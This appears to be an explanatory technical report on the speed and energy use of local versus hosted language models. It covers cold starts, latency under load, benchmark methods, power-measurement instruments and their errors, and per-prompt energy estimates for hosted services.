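A cold start is the wait while a server loads a model that is not yet in memory. It depends mostly on the file's size and the disk's speed. Reading a 13.5 GB file at 3 GB a second takes about 5 seconds, and reading Flash-Next's 126 GB takes about 42, before any other startup work. Hegghammer reports about 30 seconds for Qwen3.8-27B on his two older graphics cards, which then generate more than 50 tokens a second. Keeping the model loaded avoids the wait but uses power, and Li and colleagues estimate that it uses more energy than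 reloading once the model has been idle for about 18 minutes. Hosted models also have cold starts. When Joshua8 AI called gpt-oss-120b through OpenRouter, the first token took 0.64 seconds if the model was warm and more than 10 if it was cold. A test should time the first request separately and leave it out of the averages, unless the user will often face cold starts.

Time to first token does not measure the delay that reasoning tokens add before the answer. If the service streams its reasoning, the first token is part of that reasoning, and if it hides the reasoning, the user sees a pause. Artificial Analysis therefore also reports time to first answer token. A model that reasons for 1,000 tokens takes 97 seconds to begin its answer at 10.3 tokens a second, and 18 seconds at 55 tokens a second. Local models may also reason more. In two tasks that Li and colleagues examined closely, reasoning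 made up 74% and 81% of the local model's output, compared with 12% and 19% for the hosted model at its lowest reasoning level.

Sometimes a model doesn't stop reasoning. Kimi K2.5, another very large open-weight model, averaged 150 seconds per diagram in Leitch's tests at temperature 0. At temperature 0.1, single tests took up to 250 minutes, and the batch ran for over 22 hours. A limit on output tokens prevents this, but causes some tasks to fail.

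Finally, several people may share the machine. On Joshua8 AI's card, one request at a time ran at 175 tokens a second, and four together produced 505, or 126 each. With 64 requests the total was only 515, so each user got 8 tokens a second. The total levelled off surprisingly early, which may be due more to that server's settings than to the card. Sharing helps much less when conversations are long. On the GB10, Li and colleagues got 68 tokens a second from five streams with 19,000 tokens of context each, nearly three times the rate of one stream. Once the contexts had passed 100,000 tokens, five streams together produced about 21 tokens a second, roughly the same as one alone.

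To find this limit, a tester can copy the load test that Artificial Analysis uses for hardware. It sends 1, 2, 4, 8 and more requests at once until total output stops rising. The standard version uses 1,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens, so someone who plans to run agents should test with a longer input.

### Why hosted speed varies

A request to a hosted model has to cross a network. Light in optical fibre covers about 200 km per millisecond, so a round trip between London and a data centre in Iowa takes at least 65 milliseconds, and opening a new connection takes several round trips. This delay hardly matters for a single question. The opinion piece *When the Round Trip Is the Bug* (tianpan.co) points out that an agent incurs the delay again on each sequential call, and that streaming the text hides it only on the last call.

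The request may then wait in a queue. In the simplest model of a queue, with random arrivals and one server, the average wait is u ÷ (1 − u) times the average service time, where u is the share of time the server is busy. The average wait is therefore one service time at 50% utilisation, nine at 90% and nineteen at 95%. A server that batches requests behaves differently in detail, but its waits also rise steeply near full load. *Benchmark Suite Results*, from MLCommons, the non-profit consortium that runs the MLPerf speed tests, gives this rise as a reason not to rely on averages.

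A provider can run more conversations on each chip, which increases total output but slows each reply. Some providers sell this choice as service tiers, charging extra for faster replies or less for requests that can wait, so a measurement of response time should include the tier. MLPerf's limits for gpt-oss-120b give an idea of the range. Its "interactive" test allows 15 milliseconds per output token, or at least 67 tokens a second, and its "server" test allows 80 milliseconds, or at least 12.5 tokens a second (MLCommons, 2026).

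Two tests of the same hosted model can give very different response times. Extrapolated to a short prompt, Epoch AI's measurements for Claude Sonnet 5 give about half a second to the first token. Kasnesis and colleagues waited 2.1 seconds for the same model to return a label of at most ten tokens. Location, connection, time of day and settings could all have contributed, but neither test shows how much each did. Response times also change between model versions. Epoch AI found that GPT-6.1 Sol took longer than GPT-6 Sol to produce the first token for a 50,000-token prompt (2.3 seconds, up from 1.3) but less time for an 850,000-token prompt (15.1 seconds, down from 17.4).

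Epoch AI's method is a good model for timing a hosted service. Its program measured the time from just before it sent a request to the arrival of the first non-empty piece of text. It kept one connection open, sent requests one after another, and shuffled short and long prompts so that a slow spell at the provider would not affect only one length. It also began every prompt with the same cached text. For Sonnet 5 at 100,000 tokens, this cut the typical scatter from 0.32 to 0.14 seconds, possibly because the provider then sent all the requests to the same group of servers. Using the same cached text helps in studying the model, but it removes some of the variation that an ordinary customer meets. Buyers should time requests as their own program will send them, at the hours when they will use it, over several days.

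### How independent testers sample speed

Artificial Analysis tests each hosted service every six hours from one Google data-centre region in the central United States. It sends single requests of about 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 input tokens, and since November 2026 it has also run agent tasks with many turns and tool calls. Every service gets the same prompts within a run, and all tests run under sustained load. The firm takes the median of each run, averages the medians over five days, and gives each kind of workload equal weight in the headline figure. It forbids providers from recognising its traffic and treating it better, and uses independent test accounts to check that they comply.

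These choices make the rankings fair to providers, but they leave out much of what one user experiences. The five-day figure rests on about 20 runs, so a slow hour each afternoon barely affects it, and medians hide the slowest responses. A service under sustained load rarely goes cold, so the results mostly miss cold-start delays. Users in Europe or Asia will see different network delays. Three of the four workloads are long prompts or agent tasks, so the 1,000-token result is more relevant than the headline figure to someone who asks short questions. Failed requests count as a speed of zero, but an occasional failure barely changes a median, so the separate error rate is also worth checking.

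According to its *Benchmarking Methodology*, Artificial Analysis estimates "time per task" by dividing the number of answer and reasoning tokens a model needs per task by its output speed, which is measured in separate speed tests. The estimate excludes the time an agent spends waiting for tools.

MLPerf tests computers instead of services, and the companies that make or sell them run the tests under common rules. In its 2026 test of gpt-oss-120b, a system has to keep 99% of requests under limits on both time to first token (2 seconds in the interactive test, 3 in the server test) and time per output token. The prompts ask for summaries of health articles at low reasoning effort, with an average of 5,000 tokens in and 1,250 out. Inputs range from 600 to 15,000 tokens, according to Red Hat, which submitted results. The average reply must be within 10% of a reference length, so that nobody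 gains speed by shortening answers. MLCommons checks the model's accuracy separately, on hard maths, science and coding problems at high effort, with replies of up to 32,768 tokens. The speed results are therefore little help in estimating how long someone would wait for the model to work through a hard problem.

Companies also choose which tests and machines to enter. The Decoder, a technology news site, noted that Nvidia's records in that round included systems with 288 GPUs, while AMD compared eight-GPU machines. A newer benchmark, MLPerf Endpoints, addresses some of these gaps. According to MLCommons (2026), its test program can connect to any service that has a web address, raise the number of simultaneous requests, and plot total output against speed per user. The charts use steps instead of smooth curves so that they don't imply speeds between measured points that no system reached.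 NVIDIA (2026) published results from version 1.0 in November, including agent workloads whose histories grow from turn to turn. The October round of the older benchmark added tests of document retrieval and of agents on small devices, according to Digital Matters' *MLPerf Inference v6.1* (2026).

### When the local model is faster

Kasnesis and colleagues timed the five kinds of model call in their home-automation program. The local models ran on a GB10 machine, one request at a time, and the times for hosted models include network delay. The first row gives the input length in Claude Haiku 4.5 tokens, and the other rows give average seconds per call.

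| | Sorting requests by type | Classifying management requests | Controlling devices | Planning automations | Writing code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input tokens | 348 | 509 | 20,921 | 7,140 | 576 |
| Qwen3.5 0.8B, local | 0.3 | 0.2 | 2.1 | 2.9 | 3.4 |
| Gemma4 12B, local | 0.4 | 0.3 | 14.0 | 9.0 | 3.2 |
| Gemma4 26B, local | 0.4 | 0.2 | 10.1 | 5.9 | 2.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, hosted | 0.9 | 0.9 | 2.5 | 3.9 | 2.7 |
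| Claude Sonnet 5, hosted | 2.1 | 2.5 | 3.2 | 5.3 | 4.6 |

On the two short classification calls, the local models were at least half a second faster than both hosted ones. Gemma4 26B tied with Haiku on writing code but was much slower on controlling devices, where the input is long and the output short. The only local model in the study that was faster than both hosted ones at controlling devices was the smallest, which returned the same empty list every time. Gemma4 12B was slower than the 26B model on four of the five kinds of call and no faster on the fifth, because it is dense and uses three times as many parameters per token.

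The user has to wait for each call in turn. To switch off a television, the program first classifies the request and then controls the device. Together, these steps take an average of 10.5 seconds with Gemma4 26B, 5.3 with Sonnet 5 and 3.4 with Haiku 4.5. The averages come from a single pass, so they don't show how long the slowest responses take.

The formula for a single request also gives the length of answer at which a local model loses its lead. With s as the local model's head start on the first token, and r₁ and r₂ as the local and hosted generation rates, the two finish together after

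s ÷ (1/r₁ − 1/r₂) output tokens

In a test by Joshua8 AI, Gemma 3 27B produced its first token after 88 milliseconds locally and 760 milliseconds through OpenRouter, a difference of 0.67 seconds. The local copy generated 65 tokens a second. If the hosted copy ran twice as fast, it would catch up after about 87 tokens, or roughly 65 words. At those speeds, an agent that makes nine short calls in a row would finish up to 6 seconds sooner locally, but a single 1,000-token answer would take about 7 seconds longer. The test used one short prompt, so the local lead would shrink or reverse with a long input.

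Hosted models have a larger speed advantage on long jobs. Leitch's fastest accurate local setup, a very large model on the Mac Studio, took 150 seconds per diagram, compared with 17 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. In the study by Li and colleagues, successful runs that built a converter model took a median of 121 minutes with local models and 23 with hosted ones. But the delay matters little when nobody is waiting. Hegghammer still uses his local model to fix formatting errors and broken links in an archive of 3,000 notes.

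## Measuring energy on your own machine

To measure the electricity a local model uses, its owner records the machine's power at short intervals while the model works, adds up the readings, and multiplies by the length of the interval:

E ≈ (P₁ + P₂ + … + Pₙ) × Δt

Here P₁ to Pₙ are the readings in watts and Δt is the interval in seconds, so E is in joules. A graphics card that draws 120 watts for a 10-second answer uses 1,200 joules, or a third of a watt-hour. Published figures usually differ because people read different parts of the machine, treat idle power differently, or divide by different units, and rarely because of the sum itself.

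### The procedure

In *Energy Efficiency of Locally Deployed LLMs*, Zähl, Dalipaj and colleagues (2026) followed a sequence of steps on a desktop graphics card. The same steps suit most home tests with short prompts.

1. Send one throwaway prompt to bring the model into memory, then wait 10 seconds.
2. Record the power for 20 seconds while the model sits idle in memory.
3. Start recording just before each real prompt and stop when the reply is complete.
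4. Run the whole set of prompts three times.
5. Unload the model and wait 15 seconds before testing the next one.

The idle reading from step 2 lets you calculate two totals. Including idle power gives everything the machine used during the run, which is the right total for a machine switched on only to run the model. Subtracting it gives only what the request added, which suits a laptop that would be on anyway. The choice matters a lot on efficient hardware. In one agent run by Li and colleagues, each output token used 1.71 joules with idle power and 0.99 without it, a difference of about 70% for the same run. Anyone publishing a figure should state which total it uses. Zähl and colleagues list the idle power of every model, but their joules per token include it.

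The last step is to divide the measured energy by the chosen unit. Energy per output token includes the energy used to process the input, so it is higher for long prompts with short answers.

Chips also draw more power as they warm up. Li and colleagues found that prefill power rose by about 0.6 watts for every degree. Alternating between two models, instead of finishing one before starting the other, keeps the second from always running on a warmer chip.

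### What each instrument reads

Graphics chips have built-in power sensors, which you can read with the manufacturer's software. Saad-Falcon and colleagues used software from three manufacturers in their measurements. You can instead use a cheap meter that plugs in between the computer and the wall socket.

| Instrument | Covers | Leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| NVML, or the nvidia-smi command that uses it (Nvidia) | On an ordinary graphics card, the whole card with its memory | Processor, main memory, power supply losses |
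| ROCm SMI (AMD) | The graphics chip or card | The rest of the computer |
| powermetrics (Apple), as Saad-Falcon and colleagues used it | The graphics part of the chip | The rest of the chip and the computer |
| CodeCarbon, a free program that combines such sensors | Graphics card and processor | Power supply losses, cooling, other devices |
| Plug-in meter | Everything behind the plug | Nothing in the computer, but it cannot separate the model from other programs |

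The sampling interval has to be short compared with the task being measured. Saad-Falcon and colleagues read the sensors every 50 milliseconds. They avoided CodeCarbon partly because it takes a reading every 15 seconds by default, so a 5-second answer can begin and end between two readings. *LLM-PowerTrace* (2026), an open dataset of power recordings from Nvidia chips, samples every 100 milliseconds and includes the full time series, which energy benchmarks seldom release. One reading a second is enough for an agent that works for an hour.

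Reading a sensor more often does not help if the sensor is slow. *Part-time Power Measurements* (Yang, Adámek and Armour, 2023) tested more than 70 Nvidia GPUs with a load that switched between high and low power, and compared about 20 of them with an external meter. Most readings were within 5% of the meter under a steady load, but the results were much worse under a changing one. On the A100 and H100, two data-centre chips, each reading covers only 25 of every 100 milliseconds. On recent consumer cards, the default reading is an average over the past second, so for a short request it includes the idle time beforehand.

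Running each of nine workloads once and trusting the readings gave an average energy error of 39%. Yang and colleagues cut this to 5% by repeating each workload 32 times or for at least 5 seconds, running four trials with random pauses between them, and discarding the readings taken while power was still rising. For sensors that measure only part of the time, they also added short delays between repetitions so that the readings covered different parts of the work. The remaining error is nearly constant for any one card, so comparing two models on the same card is reliable, but two cards with errors in opposite directions could appear to differ by 10% when they use the same amount of energy.

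Saad-Falcon and colleagues estimate that software readings are off by 10 to 15%, not counting the parts of the computer that the sensors don't cover. *Ground-Truthing AI Energy Consumption* (Fischer, 2025) measures how much those parts add on a workstation with an RTX 4090 graphics card. Fischer plugged the computer into a meter costing less than €10, pointed a camera at the display, and ran 20 language models for 15 minutes each, along with 30 image classifiers. CodeCarbon's estimates were consistently 20 to 30% below the meter. With runs that long, the coarse sampling probably mattered little, and most of the gap is hardware that the program doesn't measure. Estimates that assumed a constant power from a specification sheet were less predictable, ranging from 40% too low to 40% too high. The sheet gave 300 watts for the card, while the whole computer drew up to 534.

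The gap can be much larger on a machine that puts the processor, graphics and memory in one package. In *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs*, Yang and Armour (2026) tested the GB10, the chip in Nvidia's DGX Spark desktop computer. The whole package used 69% more energy than the graphics part alone, because the memory and the rest of the chip added a nearly constant 34 watts. For the same work, the GB10 used 39% less energy than a workstation card, the RTX PRO 6000, according to the graphics reading, but 3% more according to the package reading. The package reading is the fairer comparison because the card's own reading includes its memory.

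A plug-in meter avoids these problems and gives the figure closest to the electricity bill, but it needs longer runs. A meter that counts in steps of 0.001 kilowatt-hours moves only once every 3,600 joules, so a single short answer may not register, while several hundred in a row will. On a laptop, the battery should be full before the test starts, because the meter also counts the power used to charge it.

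### The energy of a run, phase by phase

An agent's run has stretches of decode, short bursts of prefill, and waits for tools. Li and colleagues write its energy as

E = P_idle × T + ΔP_dec × t_dec + ΔP_pre × t_pre

T is the length of the run, t_dec and t_pre are the times spent in decode and prefill, and each ΔP is the power drawn above idle in the corresponding phase. Idle power counts for the whole run because the chip draws at least that much at every moment.

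The constants were measured on a DGX Spark running Flash-Next, the mixture-of-experts model also used in the speed tests. The chip drew about 13 to 15 watts when idle and 33 to 38 while decoding. Power rose to between 50 and 59 watts for a second or two when the model read a tool's result. Decode power did not depend on the task or on how far the run had progressed, since every token takes the same work.

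One of their runs built a converter model in 80 minutes and used 175 kilojoules, or 49 watt-hours. The table shows the equation's values for that run. The idle and decode powers come from the run. The prefill share of busy time, 8.8%, comes from other runs, and the prefill power, 1.59 times the decode power above idle, comes from a separate test.

| Part of the run | Duration | Power | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
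| Idle power, throughout | 80 min | 15.3 W | 73 kJ |
| Decode, above idle | about 71 min | 20.8 W | 89 kJ |
| Prefill, above idle | about 7 min | about 33 W | 14 kJ |
| Sum of the parts | | | 176 kJ |
| Measured | | | 175 kJ |

The match is closer than the accuracy of the inputs justifies, because decode power above idle drifted by about 25% between batches of runs as the chip's temperature changed. The proportions are more useful. Idle power accounted for 42% of the energy, even though the chip was busy for 78 of the 80 minutes. Prefill accounted for only about 8%, although it drew the most power.

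These readings cover only the graphics part of the chip, so the computer drew more than this at the wall. If the 34 watts that Yang and Armour found elsewhere in the package also applied here, they would add 163 kilojoules and nearly double the total. That is a rough guess, because Yang and Armour kept the chip fully loaded with many requests, and the extra power may be lower with a single request. Neither figure includes losses in the power supply or the energy used by the separate computer that ran the agent software and the simulations, which Li and colleagues did not measure.

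### Why a clock is nearly enough

Since decode power hardly changes and the chip was busy for 94% of a typical run, energy is roughly a constant power multiplied by time. Li and colleagues tested this on 38 runs that they had not used to fit the constants. Predicting energy from duration alone gave a median error of 2.4%, compared with 1.9% using the number of tokens and 2.6% using the exact time of every request, so the extra detail made little difference.

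This makes energy easy to track. An owner can measure idle and decode power once for each model, and after that only needs to log start and end times. Each model needs its own measurement because power draw differs between models. On the same machine, the median power over a run was 34 watts for Flash-Next, 39 for gpt-oss-120b and 42 for Qwen3.8-27B.

The shortcut also fails when an agent spends much of its time waiting. Li and colleagues give the average power of a Flash-Next run as a multiple of its decode power:

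average power ≈ (0.37 + 0.63 × d) × decode power

where d is the share of the run spent generating. At a decode power of 36 watts, a run that generates 94% of the time averages about 35 watts, and one that generates half the time averages about 25. In one set of runs, where the simulation that checked each result ran inside the measured period, the average fell to between 14 and 17 watts. Predicting those runs from their length at 34 watts would have given at least twice the true energy.

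Idle energy depends on how long the chip is idle, not how long the tools run. The run in which the agent kept working during most of its simulations lasted 177 minutes and used 331 kilojoules, of which idle power accounted for 141. These results all come from one kind of device, and Li and colleagues leave open whether ordinary graphics cards behave the same way.

### Why token counts mislead

Multiplying a published figure for joules per token by the total token count in an agent's log can be wrong by a factor of more than 100. The log counts the agent's whole history again at every request, but prompt caching lets the server skip reprocessing most of it.

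In 693 runs by Li and colleagues, input made up 99% of all logged tokens, and 94.9% of the input came from the cache. The chip processed or generated only 6% of the logged tokens, so an energy estimate based on the log would be about 17 times too high. For the 80-minute run, the overcount was about 24-fold. Its log shows 13.95 million input tokens and 102,000 output tokens, but the server computed only 478,000 of the input tokens.

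Among the tokens the chip did compute, each uncached input token took about 0.03 joules above idle and each output token about 0.9, according to the estimates in the table above. Multiplying all 14 million logged tokens by the run's 1.71 joules per output token would give 24 megajoules, about 140 times the measured energy. The server's log usually records cached tokens separately, and a tester should check it before using any token total. If prompt caching is off, the chip has to process the history again on every request, which Li and colleagues estimate would mean about twenty times as much prefill work.

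### Eighteen small models on one graphics card

Zähl and colleagues measured 18 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters on an RTX 4060 Ti, a mid-range graphics card with 16 GB of memory. The models ran in Ollama at its default quantization. Each model answered 15 prompts three times. The prompts ranged from "What is the capital of France?" to a request to explain how a transformer works. A program read the card's power twice a second. Five of the models could answer with or without reasoning, and the table gives their energy per token and speed without it.

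| Model | Joules per output token | Tokens per second | Joules per prompt | Joules per prompt with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 0.28 | 329 | 99 | |
| TinyLlama 1.1B | 0.32 | 325 | 110 | |
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.54 | 207 | 267 | |
| DeepSeek-R1 1.5B | 0.61 | 214 | 157 | 621 |
| Qwen3.5 0.8B | 0.62 | 170 | 319 | 2,244 |
| Gemma 4 E2B | 0.99 | 129 | 539 | 908 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 1.20 | 113 | 361 | |
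| Phi-4-mini 3.8B | 1.45 | 94 | 277 | |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 1.87 | 69 | 879 | 3,590 |
| Mistral 7B | 2.36 | 57 | 759 | |
| DeepSeek-R1 7B | 2.44 | 58 | 748 | 1,839 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 2.48 | 58 | 821 | |

Energy per token rises roughly with model size, and the largest models used about nine times as much as the smallest. Energy per prompt follows size less closely because it also depends on answer length. Phi-4-mini used more energy per token than Llama 3.2 3B but less per prompt because its answers were shorter.

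Reasoning affected energy use more than model size did. Turning it on multiplied the energy per prompt by between 1.7 and 7 but barely changed the energy per token. Qwen3.5 0.8B used 0.64 joules per token with reasoning on and 0.62 with it off, but it wrote about seven times as many tokens with it on. It then used 2.7 times as much energy per prompt as the much larger Qwen2.5 7B. Yang and Armour compared 44 pairs of runs with reasoning on and off, most of them with larger models, and found that reasoning raised energy use by an average factor of 3.7.

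When Yang and Armour kept their chips fully loaded and let four models write very long replies, the last tokens used 2 to 4.9 times as much energy as the first, partly because the growing caches left room for fewer requests at once. A single user has no other requests to displace, which may be why reasoning hardly changed the energy per token on the RTX 4060 Ti.

The figures for the smallest models are probably too low. Zähl and colleagues assumed that the card's power reading is an average over about 100 milliseconds. Yang and colleagues tested a card of the same generation and found that it averages over a full second unless the user asks for the instant reading. Qwen2.5 0.5B took 1.6 seconds per prompt on average, so most of its readings included idle time. Its power reading averaged 63 watts and peaked at 101 watts. If the card drew 101 watts throughout, the true energy would be about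 60% higher. The same correction adds only 17% for Qwen2.5 7B, so the nine-fold gap between the two models may be closer to seven-fold.

The benchmark also has no score for answer quality, and it measures only the card's energy use. It is better for showing how much energy reasoning uses than for choosing a model.

Zähl and colleagues estimate that someone who asks for 100 answers of 300 tokens a day would save about 6.7 kilowatt-hours a year by using the most efficient model instead of the least. The card drew 12 to 26 watts with a model loaded but idle. Drawing 15 watts around the clock uses 131 kilowatt-hours a year, nearly twenty times the saving. For light use, idle time affects energy use far more than the choice of model.

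### Settings that save energy

Li and colleagues tested four settings on the DGX Spark with fixed workloads. They did not check whether the settings changed the success rate.

Locking the graphics chip's clock at half its default speed saved the most energy, cutting the task's use by 66% with almost no change in duration. This works because memory speed limits decode, so the arithmetic units run faster than they need to. The 66% probably refers to energy above idle, because a cut that large in the whole decode reading would take it from 36 watts to 12, below idle power. In that case the full reading would fall by about 40%, and the power of the whole package by perhaps a fifth. Li and colleagues also cite tests on data-centre chips in which locking the clock saved up to 32% of decode energy. A slower clock would probably slow prefill, though, and so delay jobs with long new inputs.

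Speculative decoding cut the energy per output token by 32%, because the model finishes sooner.

Running four agents at once cut the energy per token by about 60%, because total output rose 2.6-fold while power rose only from 36 to 37.6 watts. Yang and Armour saw the same effect on a server with eight H100 chips, where sending one request at a time used on average 6.6 times as much energy per token as keeping the server full. On the DGX Spark, both the energy saving and the speed-up disappear once conversations grow very long. The saving also requires having four jobs to run.

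The fourth setting is how long to keep an idle model in memory. Unloading it saves energy once

idle time > energy to load the model ÷ (idle power with the model − idle power without it)

For Flash-Next, the break-even point is the 18 minutes mentioned earlier, and it should come much sooner for a small model. For example, if loading took 1,000 joules and unloading lowered the idle power by 5 watts, the break-even point would be 200 seconds. You can measure both numbers by recording power while the model loads, while it sits idle in memory, and after you unload it. If unloading doesn't lower the idle power, only putting the machine to sleep will save energy.

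The choice of model file also affects energy use. Yang and Armour compared 28 pairs and found that storing the parameters at 8 bits instead of 16 cut energy by 27% on average and changed benchmark scores by a fraction of a point. Most people who run models at home already use 4-bit files, so they probably get this saving.

A model that does not fit on the graphics chip can use far more energy per token. Yang and Armour ran two large models with 57% and 91% of their weights in the processor's slower memory. These models used 1.8 to 7.2 times as much energy per token as expected for models of similar active size that fit on the chip. The graphics chip drew less power than usual, but the runs took 7 to 19 times as long.

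## Estimating the energy a hosted model uses

The customer of a hosted model can only estimate the electricity it uses, because the provider doesn't say which chip ran the model or how many other people shared it. A server that draws 7 kilowatts and takes 10 seconds to finish a reply uses about 19 Wh in that time. If it serves nobody else, the reply accounts for all of that energy, but if it is handling 100 conversations at once, each one's share is about 0.2 Wh.

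Providers rarely publish how much energy their models use. *Which AI Models Use the Most Energy?* (2026), from the energy news site Heatmap, reported in September that no AI company had published how its models compare in energy use. Estimates therefore rely on the few totals that companies have disclosed, calculations from a server's power and output, and measurements of open-weight models on data-centre chips.

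### What companies have disclosed

Google has published the most detailed figure. In *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale*, Elsworth, Huang and colleagues (2025) measured the energy used over a day or longer by every machine assigned to a model in Gemini Apps, the company's chat assistant. They included the models that sort and rank prompts, and divided the total energy by the number of prompts. This gave 0.24 Wh for the median text prompt in May 2025.

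Google also reports 0.10 Wh, a figure meant to resemble a typical laboratory benchmark. It counts only prompts handled in the most efficient tenth of Google's data centres, whereas the chips alone used 0.14 Wh across all of them.

| Part of the energy | Average of all data centres (Wh) | Most efficient tenth (Wh) |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips | 0.14 | 0.10 |
| The server's processor and memory | 0.06 | 0.04 |
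| Idle machines kept ready for busy periods and failures | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Cooling and power distribution | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Sum | 0.24 | 0.17 |

About half of the gap between 0.10 and 0.24 comes from counting more equipment, and the other half from including less efficient sites. Neither figure covers training, data storage, the network outside the data centre or the user's device.

Multiplying the median energy per prompt that Elsworth and colleagues report by the number of prompts doesn't give total consumption. They calculate the average energy per prompt for each model, rank the models by it, and use the average of whichever model handles the middle prompt. If 60% of prompts went to a small model that averages 0.24 Wh and 40% to a large one that averages 2 Wh, the method would give 0.24 Wh, although the average over all prompts would be 0.94 Wh. They chose the median because a few very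 heavy prompts distort an average, which is reasonable for describing a typical prompt.

The median figure also goes out of date quickly. Google says the energy used by its median prompt fell 33-fold in the year to May 2025, which implies about 8 Wh a year earlier. Most of the fall came from changes to the models. Under this method, the figure would fall if the median prompt moved from a large model to a small one, even if neither model had become more efficient.

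In June 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in a blog post that an average ChatGPT query used about 0.34 Wh. He did not say how OpenAI calculated the figure, what equipment it covers, how long the query was or which model answered it. Elsworth and colleagues point out that the figure therefore can't be compared with other estimates. Altman's figure is also an average, while Google's is a median, so the higher figure for ChatGPT does not mean that it uses more energy than Gemini.

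Berget AI, a small provider of open-weight models, has published a newer estimate. Its *New open-source method shows the same AI request emits 8.5 times more* (2026) calculates that a typical request to Kimi K3, a large open-weight model, uses about 4 Wh, based partly on measurements of the company's own infrastructure. That is 17 times Google's figure, but the request is much longer than a simple chat question, with 5,000 input tokens and 387 output tokens. The calculation also divides the server's energy among a typical day's requests, including the energy it uses in quiet hours, and a small provider may have more of those. One of Berget's Nvidia B300 chips draws 236 watts when idle.

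The 4 Wh figure probably leaves out cooling. Berget AI reports that the same request in Texas causes 3.2 grams of emissions, 90% of them from electricity, on a grid that emits 333 grams per kilowatt-hour. At that rate, the request uses about 8.6 Wh.

### Calculating it from the server's power

Where a company discloses nothing, an outsider can estimate the energy from how much power a full server draws and how many tokens it produces:

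energy per request (Wh) = PUE × server power (W) × output tokens ÷ (tokens per second × 3,600)

Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the data centre's total energy divided by the energy its computers use. The tokens per second are the total across all conversations on the server, so the formula already includes the effect of batching.

Oviedo, Kazhamiaka and colleagues (2025), in *Energy Use of AI Inference, Efficiency Pathways, and Test-Time Scaling*, applied this formula to five open-weight models. They assumed a server with eight Nvidia H100 chips that typically draws about 70% of its 10.2-kilowatt maximum under load. PUE ranged mostly from 1.05 to 1.40. They took throughput from published benchmarks of fully loaded servers.

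For Llama 3.1 405B, one benchmark gives 3,662 tokens a second with inputs of 500 tokens and replies of 2,000. With a PUE of 1.2, a reply of 300 tokens then uses

1.2 × 7,140 × 300 ÷ (3,662 × 3,600) ≈ 0.19 Wh

The table repeats this for three other models. DeepSeek-R1 needs ten chips, so its server draws 8,750 watts instead of 7,140.

| Model | Tokens per second | Worked by hand, 300 tokens (Wh) | Median found by Oviedo and colleagues (Wh) |
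|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x22B | 21,422 | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 14,630 | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3,662 | 0.19 | 0.39 |
| DeepSeek-R1 671B | 1,300 | 0.67 | 0.63 |

For the first three models, the published medians are about twice the hand-worked figures, probably mainly because the benchmark replies are 2,000 tokens long. With shorter replies, the server spends more of its time processing input and so produces fewer output tokens a second. Oviedo and colleagues fit a curve to allow for this.

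Throughput is also the least certain input. For Llama 3.1 405B, the paper lists another benchmark with the same chips, precision and text lengths that gives 2,050 tokens a second, which would raise the energy estimate from 0.19 Wh to 0.35 Wh. The curve for DeepSeek-R1 is based on only three benchmark results.

The researchers drew 10,000 random combinations of reply length, power and PUE. For the three models above 200 billion parameters, the median was 0.31 Wh and the middle half of the results ran from 0.16 to 0.60 Wh. They note that Google's and Altman's figures both fall in this range. This is only weak confirmation, because the range spans nearly a factor of four and they did not study the models behind Gemini and ChatGPT. All eight researchers work for Microsoft, which sells AI services, though anyone can redo the calculation from the public inputs.

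Here too, multiplying the median by the number of queries would underestimate the total. A billion such queries a day would use an estimated 0.73 GWh, or 0.73 Wh per query, compared with the median of 0.31 Wh. Some of the difference comes from long replies, which raise the average but not the median. The rest is a factor of 1.31 for quiet hours, networking and spare servers, which the median figure leaves out.

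Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026) gives a still higher figure of about 0.6 Wh for the response to a 100-word message to a free chatbot, including a share of the energy used to develop the model. Epoch AI's 2025 estimate for GPT-4o was 0.3 Wh without development. The newer page does not give the development share, and it can't be worked out from the two estimates. A comparison with a local model is simpler if it leaves development out on both sides, since training an open-weight model also takes energy that a meter at home doesn't record.

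Reasoning raises all these figures. With a median reply of 5,000 tokens instead of 300, Oviedo and colleagues estimate 3.91 Wh, about 13 times as much. This is probably too low, because they assume that a server's throughput stays constant in very long replies, when in practice it tends to fall.

### Measuring open-weight models on data-centre chips

Anyone who can rent the right hardware can measure an open-weight model's energy use directly. *Where Do the Joules Go?* (Chung, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the latest measurements from the University of Michigan's ML.ENERGY project, covering 46 models, including image and video generators, in 1,858 configurations on Nvidia's H100 and newer B200 chips.

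In one method for measuring a language model's energy use, researchers send the server enough requests to fill its batch and start measuring once the number in progress levels off. They divide the energy the chips use during this steady state by the number of tokens generated in it to get joules per token. This excludes the warm-up and the period at the end when the batch is only partly full. They repeat the measurement with different batch sizes and numbers of chips, and use the most efficient setting when they compare models.

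Larger batches cut the energy per token by a factor of three to five. Yang and Armour found a larger saving of 6.6-fold on H100s, probably in part because they started from a single request. Most of the saving comes from sharing the work of reading the weights across requests. In *Your Laptop Is the Least Efficient AI Data Centre*, Adolf (2026) calculates from 2017 measurements that reading a 70-billion-parameter model at 4 bits from data-centre memory takes about 1.1 joules per token. When 32 conversations share each read, this falls to about 0.03 joules per token.

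Ignoring batching can therefore make an estimate far too high. Oviedo and colleagues compare two kinds of energy measurements for Llama 3.1 70B, adjusted to the same precision. The AI Energy Score, a public leaderboard that sends one request at a time, gives about 1 Wh per query, while tests with full batches give 0.04 to 0.05 Wh. Different prompts and software may explain part of this gap, but it is too large for them to be the main cause.

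Chip memory limits how large a batch can be. gpt-oss-120b fits on one H100 but leaves so little memory free that the server could handle only 64 requests at once. With two H100s it handled 2,048, and the lowest energy per token Chung and colleagues could reach fell by 68%. Providers don't publish how they balance this saving against the speed of each reply, so outsiders can't tell how large the batches are.

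Long replies have a similar effect because each conversation's cache takes up memory. An example is Qwen 3 32B, an open-weight model that can answer with or without reasoning, running on a single B200.

| | Ordinary chat | Hard science questions, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Average output tokens | 627 | 7,035 |
| Largest batch | 512 | 128 |
| Joules per token at a batch of 128 | 0.209 | 0.312 |
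| Joules per token at the largest batch | 0.151 | 0.312 |
| Joules per response | 95 | 2,192 |

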